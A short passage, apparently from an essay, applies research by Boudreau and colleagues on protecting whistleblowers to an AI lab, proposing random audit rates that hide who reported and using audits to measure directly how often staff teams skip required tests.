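The lab can start with few audits. Boudreau and colleagues summarise the theory as advising organisations to start with little enforcement, make their response reveal less about whether anyone reported until people are willing to report, and then increase enforcement without revealing more. For example, the lab could begin by auditing 20% of teams with a report and 10% of those without. If staff start to report, it could raise these figures to 60% and 30%. An audit would still be twice as likely after a report, so it would still only double the manager's estimate of the odds that somebody reported.

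People may change their behaviour once they understand the system. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers might threaten harsher retaliation and that workers might falsely accuse managers. A fall in reports could then mean less misconduct or more fear. An AI lab can tell which because its random audits also measure misconduct directly. If auditors find missing tests on five of every 100 teams that nobody reported, the lab will know that its staff are keeping quiet or haven't noticed.
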